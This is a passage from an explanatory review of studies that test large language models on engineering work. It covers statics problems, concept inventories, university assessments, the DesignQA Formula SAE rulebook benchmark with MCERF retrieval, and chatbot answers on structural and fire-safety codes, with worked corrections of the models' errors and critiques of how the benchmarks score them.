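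The next task was a 6 m beam with supports at 2 m (A) and 6 m (B) and a load of 20 kN/m on the first 2 m, which overhangs A. The load totals 40 kN and acts 1 m to the left of A, so it tends to lift the beam off B. Taking moments about A gives 40 × 1 = B × 4, so B has to hold the beam down with 10 kN, and A pushes up with 50 kN.

GPT-4o gave upward forces of 10 kN at A and 30 kN at B, while o1-preview gave 30 kN at A and 10 kN at B. Both pairs add up to 40 kN, so the vertical forces balance, but the moments do not. The o1-preview answer would be right if the load were between the supports, 1 m to the right of A. Both models probably applied the usual pattern for a load between two supports to a beam with an overhang.

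GPT-4o got the support reactions wrong but still gave the correct shear force and bending moment at C, midway between the supports. The moment there is −20 kN·m, but GPT-4o's reaction of 30 kN pushing up 2 m from C would give +60 kN·m. A grader who checked only the results at C would have given full marks. GPT-4o still got the reactions wrong after the researchers showed it a worked example that differed only in the size of the load.

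Llama-3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024, made similar mistakes in *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025). In one beam problem, it left out the moment equation and wrongly split the load equally between the two supports. In another, it calculated the correct magnitude of a reaction force but gave its direction as downward instead of upward.

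Hope and colleagues then moved on to a truss, a frame of straight bars joined at their ends. Each bar is either in tension, which stretches it, or in compression, which squeezes it. Engineers can find these forces with the method of joints, taking one joint at a time and requiring the forces on it to balance.

Both models found the correct support forces for the nine-bar truss. GPT-4o then calculated the force correctly in three bars, got the size right but the sign wrong in three, and got the other three wrong altogether. The sign shows whether a bar is in tension or compression, which matters because a slender bar that can safely carry a large tension may buckle under the same compression.

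The o1-preview solution clearly misapplied a rule for identifying bars that carry no force. It listed BD and DE as probable examples because joints B and D had no loads. The rule is that if three bars meet at an unloaded joint and two of them lie in a straight line, the third carries no force. But four bars meet at B, and no two of the three bars at D lie in a straight line, so the rule applies to neither joint. DE carries 800 kN and BD about 533 kN.

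The researchers wrote a longer prompt with a sign convention and a partly worked joint. With it, o1-preview got the size of every force right but still put bar BC in compression instead of tension. The prompt also contained a sign error. If tension is positive, the horizontal forces at joint A give F_AC + F_AB cos θ = 0, but the printed prompt has a minus sign. Following it literally would put AC in compression, when it is in tension. This error can't fully explain the trouble with BC, because the models could have found the force in that bar from the vertical forces at another joint.

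### A force that does not exist

The models also sometimes added non-existent forces when using the method of joints, and did so more often when the prompt included an image. A hypothetical mistake at joint C of the same truss shows the effect of such a force.

A free-body diagram shows an object on its own, with an arrow for every outside force on it. At C, two horizontal bars pull left and right, a vertical bar pulls up and a 600 kN load pulls down:

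```
               F_BC
                ↑
                |
    F_AC  ←---- C ----→  F_CE
                |
                ↓
              600 kN
```

The vertical forces must cancel, so F_BC is 600 kN in tension. Suppose a chatbot adds an upward "support reaction" of 300 kN at C, writes F_BC + 300 − 600 = 0, and concludes that F_BC is 300 kN. The equation balances because the chatbot solved it for F_BC, but nothing supplies the extra 300 kN. With only 300 kN in the bar, the real joint would have an unbalanced downward load of 300 kN.

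A grader can catch the error by asking what exerts each force. Only three bars and a load act on joint C, and the truss's supports are at A and F. Adding up the forces on the whole truss also shows the error. The loads total 600 + 900 = 1,500 kN and the real supports push up with 700 + 800 = 1,500 kN, but the invented reaction would raise the upward total to 1,800 kN.

The missing 300 kN also causes errors later in the chatbot's solution. Because BC pulls down on joint B with too little force, bar BE has to pull down with 400 kN instead of 100. At joint E, the other end of BE, the bars then pull up with 1,200 kN against a load of 900.

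GPT-4o's first solution gave bar BC the wrong sign. It put the bar in compression at 600 kN, so the bar would push down on joint C along with the load. The diagram contains only real forces, but they leave 1,200 kN unbalanced.

### Exam scores

Hope and colleagues compared the models with students using a statics exam on which 705 first-years had averaged 75%. They tried different prompts on a similar exam with altered questions. Prompts worked best when they both asked for every step of the reasoning and warned the model about directions and signs. Image prompts, which the researchers could test only on GPT-4o, worked worst. With the better text prompts, both models scored about 70% or more, but the researchers still judged them weaker than the students.

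A custom version of ChatGPT with the most useful instructions built in then scored 82% on the original exam, placing it in the top 36% of students. On the second exam, it scored 86% from text but only 50% from images. It could consult the first exam and its marking rubric during the second, so the 86% is partly an open-book result. In one image question, it calculated a compressive force in a rope, which is impossible because a rope can only pull.

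### Misread drawings and missing concepts

A later study, *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (Culleton and Chang, 2026), returned to the problem of drawings with ChatGPT-5, released in August 2025. Culleton and Chang first tried textbook problems, but ChatGPT did not answer them reliably, especially in three dimensions, where it sometimes mixed up the axes. They then had it write its own statics problems, selected 25, redrew them as diagrams, and finally changed the numbers in the diagrams.

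| ChatGPT-5, correct answers | Text | Diagram | Diagram with new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual questions (8) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Direct calculations (7) | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Multi-step problems (10) | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| All (25) | 25 | 17 | 15 |

ChatGPT's perfect score on the text questions is not surprising, since ChatGPT had written them. Google's Gemini got 15 of the 25 text questions right and none of the ten multi-step problems. The paper does not specify which version of Gemini was used.

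ChatGPT usually followed a suitable procedure, and changing the numbers made little difference. Culleton and Chang blame the drop mainly on its multi-step reasoning and its use of what it had read from the diagrams, rather than on poor image recognition. But ChatGPT solved all the text versions, which needed the same steps, so it must have misread the diagrams or lost track of the values it had read.

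A model can use a suitable procedure and still misread the problem. In one of the problems, the load on a 6 m beam increases from zero at the left end to 12 kN/m at the right. The load totals 36 kN and acts 4 m from the left end, so the left support carries 12 kN and the right one 24 kN. A model that put the heavy end on the left would swap the two answers even though its method was correct. Researchers could detect this by asking the model to list how it has interpreted the problem before calculating.

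Gao, Merzdorf and colleagues had an earlier model, GPT-4o, explain its answers, which makes the two faults easier to separate. In *An Assessment of ChatGPT 4o's Performance on Mechanical Engineering Concept Inventories* (2025), they gave it four published concept inventories, which check whether students understand a subject's main ideas, and a ten-question class test. Two professors independently marked its choices and reasoning, and agreed on nearly every item in most of the tests.

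GPT-4o chose the correct answer on 27 of 33 questions without images (82%) and 38 of 86 with images (44%). On the Force Concept Inventory, a test of basic ideas about motion and forces, it got all ten text questions right and half of the 20 with images. The image questions may also have been harder, so trouble reading the images may not explain the whole gap.

GPT-4o answered 11 of the 28 questions in the mechanics of materials inventory correctly. Eight of the professors' 20 comments describe a misread drawing or graph. For example, GPT-4o repeatedly failed to recognise the free ends of beams, and once gave a correct explanation but misidentified the top of the beam.

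Four other comments concern the moment of inertia, the I in the buckling formula for the table leg. For a rectangle of width b and height h, it is bh³/12, so a plank three times as wide as it is thick is nine times as stiff on its edge as flat. GPT-4o left this quantity out or misunderstood it, so a clearer drawing alone would not have fixed the error. GPT-4 had made a related mistake with the back of the MIT chair.

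Two of the remaining comments show the value of marking the reasoning separately. On one question, GPT-4o chose the right answer for completely wrong reasons. On another, it used what the professor called a popular but incorrect definition of stress, probably from its training text.

The class test also included five free-body diagrams, and GPT-4o got none right. One question needed only a single rod with three contact forces, a 300 N force and a moment, but GPT-4o drew a complicated machine covered in irrelevant forces. Because the task called for an image rather than a calculation, this may reflect poor drawing more than an error about which forces act on the rod.

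Researchers have since given concept inventories to GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025. Newer benchmarks also require models to read diagrams. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tests thirteen models on truss problems, includes a drawing with every task, and excludes models that cannot read drawings. In 163 of its tasks, the model receives a student's solution with a sign error in the moments and must determine whether the work is correct and where it goes wrong.

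### How results vary by type of assessment

In *ChatGPT versus engineering education assessment*, Nikolic, Daniel and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT more broadly, using assessments from ten subjects at seven Australian universities. They ran the tests in early 2023, when ChatGPT used GPT-3.5. A year later the team repeated the exercise with newer tools and reported the results in *ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, SciSpace and Wolfram versus Higher Education Assessments* (Nikolic, Sandison and colleagues, 2024).

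| Assessment | GPT-3.5, early 2023 | GPT-4, early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics final exam | 65% | 100% |
| Physics final exam | 70% | 78% |
| Manufacturing final exam | 64% | 74% |
| Manufacturing assignment | 0% | 17% |
| Introductory laboratory quiz | 15% | 17% |
| Programming final exam | 100% | 100% |
| Second programming project | 0% | 0% |

Across ten numerical exams and assignments, the average rose from 54% to 76%. The programming results resemble those from Illinois. Every chatbot got full marks on the exam, but all scored zero on the second project, which had many design restrictions and required extensive work on a data file.

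Markers gave essays, reports and presentations only a verdict such as pass, fail or "component pass", because they knew a chatbot had written the work. Most written reflections passed. On laboratory reports, the tools could at best pass some components or reach a borderline pass, because they could not carry out the experiment. They also failed most assessments that depended on a live interview or discussion.

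The Australian markers coordinated the subjects, and when an answer failed, they reworded the prompt until it passed or they gave up. Their results show what a knowledgeable user could get from a chatbot, whereas the Illinois researchers wanted to find out what an uninterested user could get.

In the 2024 study, GPT-4 also used an incorrect equation for the shape factor of a solid object. The paper doesn't print the equation, so GPT-4 may have invented it, misstated it or used a real equation meant for something else. After the researchers corrected it, GPT-4 calculated the volumes correctly but not the surface areas, and its answer was still wrong.

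In another problem, GPT-4 read two forces and their angles correctly from a diagram but resolved them wrongly. The horizontal part of an 80 N force was 80 sin 30° = 40 N, but GPT-4 used 80 cos 30°, about 69 N. It also ignored that the other force, with a horizontal part of about 24 N, pointed left. Together these mistakes turn a horizontal total of about 16 N into about 93 N. Both formulas are real, but the cosine one gives the horizontal part only when the angle is measured from the horizontal.

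No tool could draw a correct free-body diagram of a man pulling a box. Gemini listed the arrows in words but left out a force. A missing force upsets equilibrium just as an invented one does, but a grader has to notice that it is missing. The researchers retried some of the image questions when GPT-4o came out in May 2024. GPT-4o solved a circuit with two power sources that GPT-4 had got wrong, but still failed on the shape factor.

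ChatGPT's performance depends on the subject as well as the type of assessment. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) 24x7 Tutor* (Nikolic, Vu and colleagues, 2026), three research assistants tested chatbots as tutors on 35 topics. ChatGPT-4 did well in electrical engineering and mathematics but less well in mechanical engineering, and minor inaccuracies were frequent. The study appeared in January 2026 but tested models from 2023 and 2024. The best models of 2026 score close to the maximum on some sets of engineering problems.

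## Quoting and applying the Formula SAE rulebook

Some engineering rules, such as the minimum wheelbase of a student racing car, can only be checked against the document that sets them. Researchers can test how models handle such rules by supplying the document, asking questions about it and comparing the answers with the text.

*DesignQA* (Doris, Grandi and colleagues, 2024) tested how well AI models could quote and apply the 140-page rulebook of Formula SAE, a competition in which student teams design, build and race a car. The researchers came from MIT, its student racing team and the software company Autodesk. The racing team supplied computer-aided design (CAD) models and test data for its car, so the AI models had probably not seen the pictures in training.

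### Six tasks

The test has 1,451 questions of six kinds.

| Task | Example question | Correct answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote a rule | What does rule V.1.2 state exactly? | "The vehicle must have a minimum wheelbase of 1525 mm." | 1,192 |
| List the rules on a subject | Which rules are relevant to suspension? | V.3.1.1, V.3.1.2, V.3.1.3 and others | 30 |
| Name a part | Which part is highlighted in pink? | Chassis, frame or space frame | 31 |
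| Spot a part | Is the front hoop visible in the close-up? | No | 62 |
| Check a dimension | Does the drawing comply with rule T.7.7.1a? | Yes | 120 |
| Check performance | Does the design comply with rule F.8.7.2? | No | 16 |

The first two tasks need only the text. To name or spot a part, such as the front hoop, a roll bar near the steering wheel, the model has to recognise it in pictures of the car. The last two tasks combine a rule with a picture, such as a dimensioned drawing or a plot of the stresses in a part. In these, the model has to explain its answer before giving a yes or no.

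A script generated the quoting questions, which make up 82% of the test, while people wrote the picture questions. An overall average would mostly measure quoting, so Doris and colleagues reported each task separately.

### How F1 scores a list of rules

In the listing task, a model can go wrong by leaving out relevant rules or by adding others. Precision is the share of the returned rules that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct rules that the model returned. The F1 score combines them:

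F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the correct list has four rules, V.3.1.1 to V.3.1.4, and a model returns five: V.3.1.1, V.3.1.2, V.3.1.3, T.7.2.1 and V.3.1.99. Three of the five are correct, so precision is 3/5 = 0.60 and recall is 3/4 = 0.75. F1 is 0.90/1.35, or 0.67.

The two wrong entries are different kinds of error. T.7.2.1 is a real rule about aerodynamics, and anyone who looked it up would see that it was irrelevant. V.3.1.99 is invented in this example, but the model's score would still be 0.67 if it had returned a second real but irrelevant rule instead.

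F1 therefore does not measure invention. To measure it, a grader should also count the returned rule numbers that are absent from the rulebook, which here is one in five. The researchers did not report this count. A script could produce it in seconds, but it would have to search the complete rulebook. The researchers' list of 1,192 rules omits headings without text and most administrative rules, so a real number could look invented if checked only against that list.

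The researchers built the answer key by searching for the subject word, such as "suspension", then adding sub-rules and cross-referenced rules. The key could therefore omit a rule that affects the suspension without using the word, and a model that listed that rule would lose marks.

### How F1 scores a quotation

For quotations, a script applies the same formula to words. It first converts the text to lowercase and removes punctuation and articles, which leaves eight words of rule V.1.2. The answers below are made up.

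| Answer to "What does rule V.1.2 state exactly?" | Matching words | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The exact rule | 8 of 8 | 1.00 |
| The exact rule with "V.1.2" in front | 8 of 9 | 0.94 |
| The rule with 1225 mm instead of 1525 mm | 7 of 8 | 0.88 |
| "The vehicle must have a minimum mirror width of 90 mm" | 6 of 9 | 0.71 |
| The exact rule followed by eight words of a sub-rule | 8 of 16 | 0.67 |
| "I cannot find it" | 0 of 4 | 0.00 |

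The misstated rule scores much better than a correct quotation that continues into a sub-rule, even though it would allow a car 30 cm too short. The made-up mirror rule scores 0.71 because rules share so much of their wording, while an honest refusal scores zero. This scoring encourages guessing, which Kalai and colleagues criticised in other benchmarks.

### What models scored in 2024

Doris and colleagues tested models between April and August 2024. GPT-4o and GPT-4 could take in the whole rulebook at once, about 70,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes). They also tested both models with simple retrieval, along with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini 1.0 and LLaVA-1.5, a small open model.

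The retrieval program split the rulebook into pieces of 250 tokens and turned each piece into an embedding. It then gave the model the 15 pieces most similar to the question (about 5% of the rulebook), or 12 for the compliance questions. In the 2025 journal version, which counts 1,449 questions, Doris and colleagues report that supplying the whole rulebook costs at least 25 times as much as simple retrieval.

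| Task | Random answers | GPT-4o, whole rulebook | GPT-4, whole rulebook | GPT-4o, passages | GPT-4, passages | Claude 3 Opus, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote a rule (F1) | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| List rules (F1) | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Name a part (F1 on letters) | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Spot a part (accuracy) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
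| Check a dimension (accuracy) | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Check performance (accuracy) | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

Simple retrieval failed badly at quoting rules. A question such as "What does rule V.3.2.4 state exactly?" has little meaning beyond the rule number for an embedding to represent, so the retrieved passages often lacked the requested rule.

When the rule was not in the text they had received, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude often said so, whereas LLaVA-1.5 made up rules. This is the clearest evidence of invention in the study, but the scores barely reflect it. LLaVA got 0.11, not far below the models that reported the missing rule. Gemini got zero because a built-in filter stopped it from repeating text.

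When given the whole rulebook, GPT-4o and GPT-4 sometimes quoted a neighbouring rule, such as V.3.2.5 instead of V.3.2.4, or one with a similar number, such as F.3.2.1 instead of V.3.2.1. These rules are real, but the answers are untraceable because a reader who looked up the requested number would find different text. When asked to list the rules on aerodynamics, GPT-4o left out three that contain the word "aerodynamic", which a text search would have found.

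The score for naming parts compares letters, so small differences in spelling lower it only slightly, and a wrong name can still earn partial credit. Given separate pictures of the steering wheel, steering column and steering rack, GPT-4o called two of them the "impact attenuator", the crushable block at the front of the car, and one the "front hoop". "Impact attenuator" shares enough letters with "steering wheel" to score about 0.34. GPT-4o's average of 0.54 therefore does not mean that it named half the parts correctly.

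The random score for dimensions is also misleading. The researchers chose 20 rules and made three drawings for each: a compliant one with the dimensions written on it, a version that broke the rule, and a compliant one with only a scale bar. They used each drawing twice, once with extra help identifying the parts. The right answer was "yes" for 80 of the 120 questions, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 0.67. GPT-4o with passages scored barely higher than that, and GPT-4 scored lower even with the whole rulebook. With passages, GPT-4 got every scale-bar question wrong, although the answer was always "yes". It sometimes wrote that it could not measure an image.

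### MCERF and retrieval from page images

In 2025, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) turned the test into a student hackathon challenge. ASME's *Design Documentation Decoded* (2025) asked teams to outperform GPT-4o given the whole rulebook. Two doctoral students from the University of Connecticut won. According to UConn's *MAM Graduate Students Take Top Spot at International ASME Student Hackathon* (2025), their system improved rule extraction and reduced hallucinations, but the announcement gives no figures for either.

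The winners then worked with colleagues, including three of the researchers behind the test, on a fuller system. Naghavi Khanghah, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MCERF*, replaced the simple retrieval with ColPali, a program that searches images of pages. It keeps headings, tables and figures in their places, and works as follows:

1. ColPali divides each page image into small patches and computes an embedding for each patch.
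2. It computes an embedding for each token of the question.
3. For each of these tokens, it finds the most similar patch on the page.
4. It adds up these best similarities to get a score for the page.
5. The system passes the highest-scoring pages to the model with the question.

Suppose a question has two tokens, whose best match scores are 0.9 and 0.7 on page A and 0.5 and 0.8 on page B. Page A ranks higher, with a total of 1.6 against 1.3, even if most of its patches are unrelated to the question. In simple retrieval, a single embedding represents all 250 tokens of a passage, so one rule number probably has little influence on it.

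The researchers mainly tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5. They ran it without the rulebook, with the simple retrieval method from 2024, and with a basic version and several specialised versions of MCERF.

| GPT-5-mini | No rulebook | Simple retrieval | MCERF, basic | MCERF, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote a rule (F1) | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| List rules (F1) | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
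| Name a part (F1 on letters) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Spot a part (accuracy) | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Check a dimension (accuracy) | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Check performance (accuracy) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The version that quoted rules best added a keyword search, which suits looking up rule numbers. For naming and spotting parts, the best version had the model reason for longer. For questions about dimensions and performance, the best version had a model first describe the picture in words, using the full image and four enlarged, overlapping quarters.

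Quoting improved most, mainly because of better retrieval. With simple retrieval, GPT-5-mini scored 0.14, slightly below GPT-4o's 0.19. Basic MCERF raised GPT-5-mini's score to 0.93 and GPT-4o's to 0.61.

Some of GPT-4o's remaining errors were probably formatting errors. After extra training on about 2% of the rules, its score rose to 0.86. That was too few examples to teach it the rest of the rulebook, so it must mainly have learned how to present an answer, for instance by leaving out sub-rules.

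Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues report an average of 0.793 for MCERF, 32.6% above the 0.598 for simple retrieval. Both averages use the best result on each task, whichever version or model achieved it. Without the quoting task, MCERF averages 0.76 and simple retrieval 0.68, a gain of 12%.

A user would also need to know which version to choose. The researchers built a program that assigned one version to each task. It picked the best every time, but it received batches of questions already sorted by task and chose among versions that the researchers had shortlisted using their results. A second program handled questions one at a time, which is closer to ordinary use. It scored 0.73 for spotting parts and 0.67 for dimensions, both below the basic version, and a model that always answered "yes" would have matched its score on dimensions.

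Listing rules remained difficult. The model lost some marks for giving a different level of detail from the answer key, as when it listed F.11.2.1.a, b and c but the key had only F.11.2.1. A system that passes a fixed number of pages to the model may also miss relevant rules on other pages. The researchers ran the whole process five times and merged the answers, but the score stayed at 0.56. This used nearly 100,000 tokens per question, more than the entire rulebook.

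The MCERF evaluation did not test GPT-5-mini with the whole rulebook, so it is unclear whether MCERF's retrieval would beat that simpler approach with the same model. Each version was also run only once. The seemingly large improvement in checking performance was three more correct answers, 15 out of 16 instead of 12.

Without the rulebook, GPT-5-mini could not recall the rules by number. It is unclear whether the model invented numbers or declined to answer, since both would score zero in the listing task. Studies of building codes have looked more closely at rules recalled without the document. When the models were asked to name parts, the researchers noticed that GPT-4o occasionally answered "I don't know", while GPT-5-mini nearly always gave a name and so produced more false names but also more correct ones.

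### Applying a rule to a drawing

Giving a model the right page of the rulebook largely solves the problem of recalling a rule's text. The model still has to find the relevant part in the drawing, work out its size and apply the rule. Models given equations instead of rules also have to decide how to use them.

A model could quote the wheelbase rule perfectly and still misapply it by misreading a drawing. The wheelbase is the distance between the front and rear axles. If a drawing gives it as two lengths, 800 mm and 750 mm, the total is 1,550 mm and the car complies, but a model that read only one length would reject the car. On another drawing, a model might mistake the car's overall length of 2,900 mm for the wheelbase and wrongly approve a car with a wheelbase of only 1,500 mm.

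GPT-4o made similar mistakes in 2024, even with the whole rulebook. Doris and colleagues describe eleven of its errors on the dimension questions without extra help:

- In five, it calculated a wrong length from the scale bar.
- In two, it read one dimension where it needed the sum or difference of two.
- In two, it mistook which parts a dimension referred to.
- In one, it read 0.9 as 9.
- In one, it referred to the wrong rule.

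Only the last error involved applying the rulebook. In its one wrong answer on performance, GPT-4o checked the heights of the drivers the car could fit against the requirement but did not check their weights, which broke the rule.

To separate finding a rule from using it, the researchers also gave LLaVA-1.5 short excerpts that were certain to contain the right rule. Its quoting score rose from 0.11 to 0.70, but its accuracy on dimensions rose only from 0.41 to 0.48. LLaVA was a weak model, so we can infer little about newer ones from this result. But Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues also found that GPT-5-mini's main difficulty with dimensions was identifying the part that the rule referred to.

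Yes-or-no scoring can hide such errors. The researchers also collected explanations, but scored them by how similar they were to human-written ones. In 2024, Gemini 1.0 got the highest or joint highest marks on two of the three similarity measures, probably because its explanations were short like the human ones. But its verdicts on dimensions were right only 53% of the time. None of these scores measures how often a model reached a correct verdict with an invented or misapplied rule.

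Drawings remained difficult for models in newer tests, although these did not include the strongest models of late 2026. In *Blueprint2CAD*, Valverde, Xie-Li and colleagues (2026) showed six models a drawing and a shaded picture and asked whether they were of the same part. Half the pairs matched, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50, and the models scored between 0.52 and 0.67. The task is harder than it sounds because the drawing always showed the front, while the picture usually showed another side. A front view gives a part's width and height, and a top view its width and depth, so the two may have little in common.

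*LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on complete engineering sheets with several views, notes and tables. An answer counted only if all its essential content was correct. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59% on mechanical drawings and averaged 53% across mechanical, architectural and transport drawings.

Adding four overlapping close-ups to each sheet raised the average of four models from 36% to 49%, so part of the problem was seeing the details. But poorly chosen close-ups can lower accuracy. When Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues used a program to cut pictures into separate regions, it sometimes broke up or lost important parts, and accuracy on dimensions fell from 0.80 to 0.43. Better views would not fix every error. In a sample of errors that Li and colleagues sorted by cause, only 12% came from misreading a local detail, while the largest group, 47%, came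 from failing to work out how the objects in a drawing related to one another.

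## Building codes, datasheets and references: tracing an answer to its source

The Formula SAE tests supplied the rulebook, so a script could compare many of the answers with it. Engineers also ask chatbots about building codes, design manuals and datasheets without attaching them. The chatbot then has to recall the rule or search for it, and the engineer has to check that the rule exists and applies.

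In *Evaluation of Current Generative AI Chatbots for Their Use in Structural Engineering*, Campbell, Phillips and Kirkpatrick (2025) put 60 questions to each of five chatbots: the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, and SE GPT, a tool the US National Council of Structural Engineering Associations launched in October 2024. A third of the questions suited a graduating student, a third an engineer about to take the licensing exam, and a third a licensed engineer. Students and practising engineers supplied half of the questions, and a sixth chatbot, Pi, wrote the rest.

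Three licensed engineers rated every answer independently, two of them without knowing which chatbot had written it. The engineers counted an answer as accurate only if it was correct, complete and easy to use. When their ratings differed, the researchers considered the engineers' reasons and the majority view.

| Chatbot | Accurate | Mixed | Inaccurate | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 8 | 11 | 68% |
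| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 37 | 11 | 12 | 62% |
| Gemini Flash | 33 | 15 | 12 | 55% |
| Copilot | 32 | 15 | 13 | 53% |
| SE GPT | 26 | 24 | 10 | 43% |

SE GPT came last but had the fewest inaccurate answers. The raters often marked its answers down to "mixed" because the equations were hard to read. Gemini got a "mixed" for wL²/8, the correct formula for the largest moment in an evenly loaded beam, because it printed raw formatting code around the exponent. The share of accurate answers therefore doesn't show how often the chatbots made false statements.

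The chatbots did well on general questions, such as the advantages of steel over concrete. All five got the same seven questions wrong, and those answers account for 35 of the 58 inaccurate ratings. All seven questions required a calculation, and six also required values or rules from a code or design manual.

### One column and five wrong answers

One of the seven questions asked for the design strength of a 20-foot-tall W14x61 steel column that is free to rotate at both ends. The chatbots had to use the 16th edition of the American Institute of Steel Construction's manual. The correct answer is 399 kips, or 399,000 pounds of force.

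The manual lists the column's area A as 17.9 square inches and its smaller radius of gyration r, a measure of how far the cross-section spreads from its axis, as 2.45 inches. For ordinary structural steel, with a stiffness E of 29,000 kips per square inch (ksi) and a yield stress F_y of 50 ksi, the calculation is:

- Slenderness: L/r = 240/2.45 = 98.
- Elastic buckling stress: F_e = π²E/(L/r)² = 29.8 ksi.
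- Nominal stress: F_n = 0.658^(F_y/F_e) × F_y = 24.8 ksi.
- Design strength: 0.9 × F_n × A = 399 kips.

SE GPT answered 7,156 kips. An engineer could reject that without opening the manual, because the steel would yield at 895 kips (50 × 17.9) even if the column could not buckle.

ChatGPT's main mistake, which is harder to notice, was using the yield stress F_y in place of F_n. The two are nearly equal for a very short column, but not for this one. Even with the right area, this would give 0.9 × 50 × 17.9 = 806 kips, about twice the real strength. ChatGPT also had the wrong area and moment of inertia, and Claude and Copilot had the wrong radius of gyration.

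Gemini followed the correct procedure but wrote F_cr, the symbol from the previous edition. It also got the wrong result. Campbell and colleagues write in their main text that Gemini calculated the stress correctly but then didn't use it, whereas in their appendix they write that it calculated the stress incorrectly.

In their published reasons, the raters never report a chatbot citing a clause that does not exist. Gemini came closest, once by making up snow and dead loads for a roof rafter and once by citing the wrong table of the steel specification for some bolts. But the rating criteria did not require raters to look up each citation, and experts in another study rarely noticed invented citation details until they were given a checklist that included looking for them.

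The raters' corrections also need checking. On the rafter question, they criticised Claude for using a factor called lambda, saying the question had asked for a design method without it. But the printed question does not name that method, and it specifies a lambda of 0.8. Claude made other mistakes in the same answer, so the rating was probably still right.

Several chatbots can give the same wrong answer, so asking more than one doesn't replace looking up the rule. Four of the five chatbots tested put a detention facility in Risk Category IV, which is for essential buildings such as hospitals, when it belongs in Category III.

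### Real rules from another country or another year

Structural engineers multiply each load by a safety factor, then add the loads that may act together. When asked how to find the governing combination, Claude gave 1.4D + 1.6L and 1.2D + 1.6W + 1.0L, where D is the structure's own weight, L the load from people and contents, and W the wind load. The raters marked both incorrect.

Both have real sources, however. The first is the basic combination in BS 8110, a former British code for concrete. The second contains the main terms of a combination in the 2005 edition of ASCE 7, the American standard for loads on buildings. The 2010 edition reduced the wind factor from 1.6 to 1.0 and raised the wind speeds on its maps to compensate. Using the old factor with the new maps would overestimate the wind load by 60%, and using the new factor with the old maps would underestimate it by almost 40%.

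The question did not name a code, so American raters expected the current American rules. By the definitions used here, Claude misapplied two real rules. A grader who searched only the current standard might have concluded that Claude had invented them.

In *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to name the place. Broader benchmarks such as AECBench (2026) cover knowledge of architecture, engineering and construction, but Qiu and colleagues found few evaluations of fire safety. They had GPT-5 draft questions on Hong Kong's fire safety code. Two architects and a fire engineer checked the drafts, and each question needed approval from two experts. The final set has 400 multiple-choice and 100 open questions.

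The researchers tested twelve models without giving them the code. They asked the multiple-choice questions once with Hong Kong named in the prompt and once without. Practising architects and fire engineers then rated open answers from four of the models, one of which ran in two modes.

| Model | Multiple choice, Hong Kong named | Multiple choice, no place named | Open answers, accuracy | Open answers, clarity |
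|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 90% | 84% | not rated | not rated |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with extended reasoning | 89% | 86% | 64 | 74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 86% | 62 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86% | 81% | 66 | 79 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 79% | 58 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 73% | 57 | 67 |

Naming Hong Kong usually raised the score by only a few points, so general knowledge of fire safety was probably enough for many of the questions. One open question, for example, describes a restaurant for 80 people with a main door that opens inwards. Hong Kong requires doors serving more than 30 people to open in the direction of escape, while the International Building Code, common in the United States, sets the threshold at 50. Either rule gives the right answer for 80 people, but a model that relied on the American rule would wrongly approve the door for a restaurant with 40.

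### What the fire-safety ratings can and cannot separate

The raters chose from fixed descriptions, each with its own score. A fully accurate answer scored 100, and one with a minor inaccuracy scored 90. Among the major problems, a real but irrelevant clause scored 80, a critical omission 60, fabricated content 30, and a fundamental misunderstanding of the rule 0.

Qiu and colleagues score a real but irrelevant clause differently from a fabricated one, which few other assessments do, but they report only average scores, which hide the distinction. If half of a model's answers are perfect (100) and half contain fabrications (30), its average is 65. A model with no fabrications gets the same average if three quarters of its answers omit something critical (60) and the rest cite an irrelevant clause (80). Claude's average of 66 therefore doesn't show whether it fabricated anything.

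The scale is also lenient on misapplied clauses. An answer that cites a real clause meant for another type of building could still score 80, even though designing to that clause could be just as dangerous as following an invented one.

The experts found the code hard to interpret as well. The researchers left out 32 of the 100 open questions because the raters disagreed strongly about the answers. Agreement on the remaining 68 was still only moderate, at about 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even Hong Kong's Buildings Department may interpret a provision in different ways. Some raters also became more sceptical once they knew an AI had written the text.

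The researchers calculated four automatic measures of similarity between the models' answers and the reference answers. None correlated significantly with the experts' ratings of accuracy, though three correlated moderately with clarity.

### The datasheets that ChatGPT had not opened

Manufacturers' datasheets are easier to check than building codes because they give most values outright. An applications engineer, who helped customers use electronic components, tried an early version of ChatGPT on real questions from work. It gave sensible general advice for finding a fault in a circuit but did much worse when a question depended on a specific datasheet.

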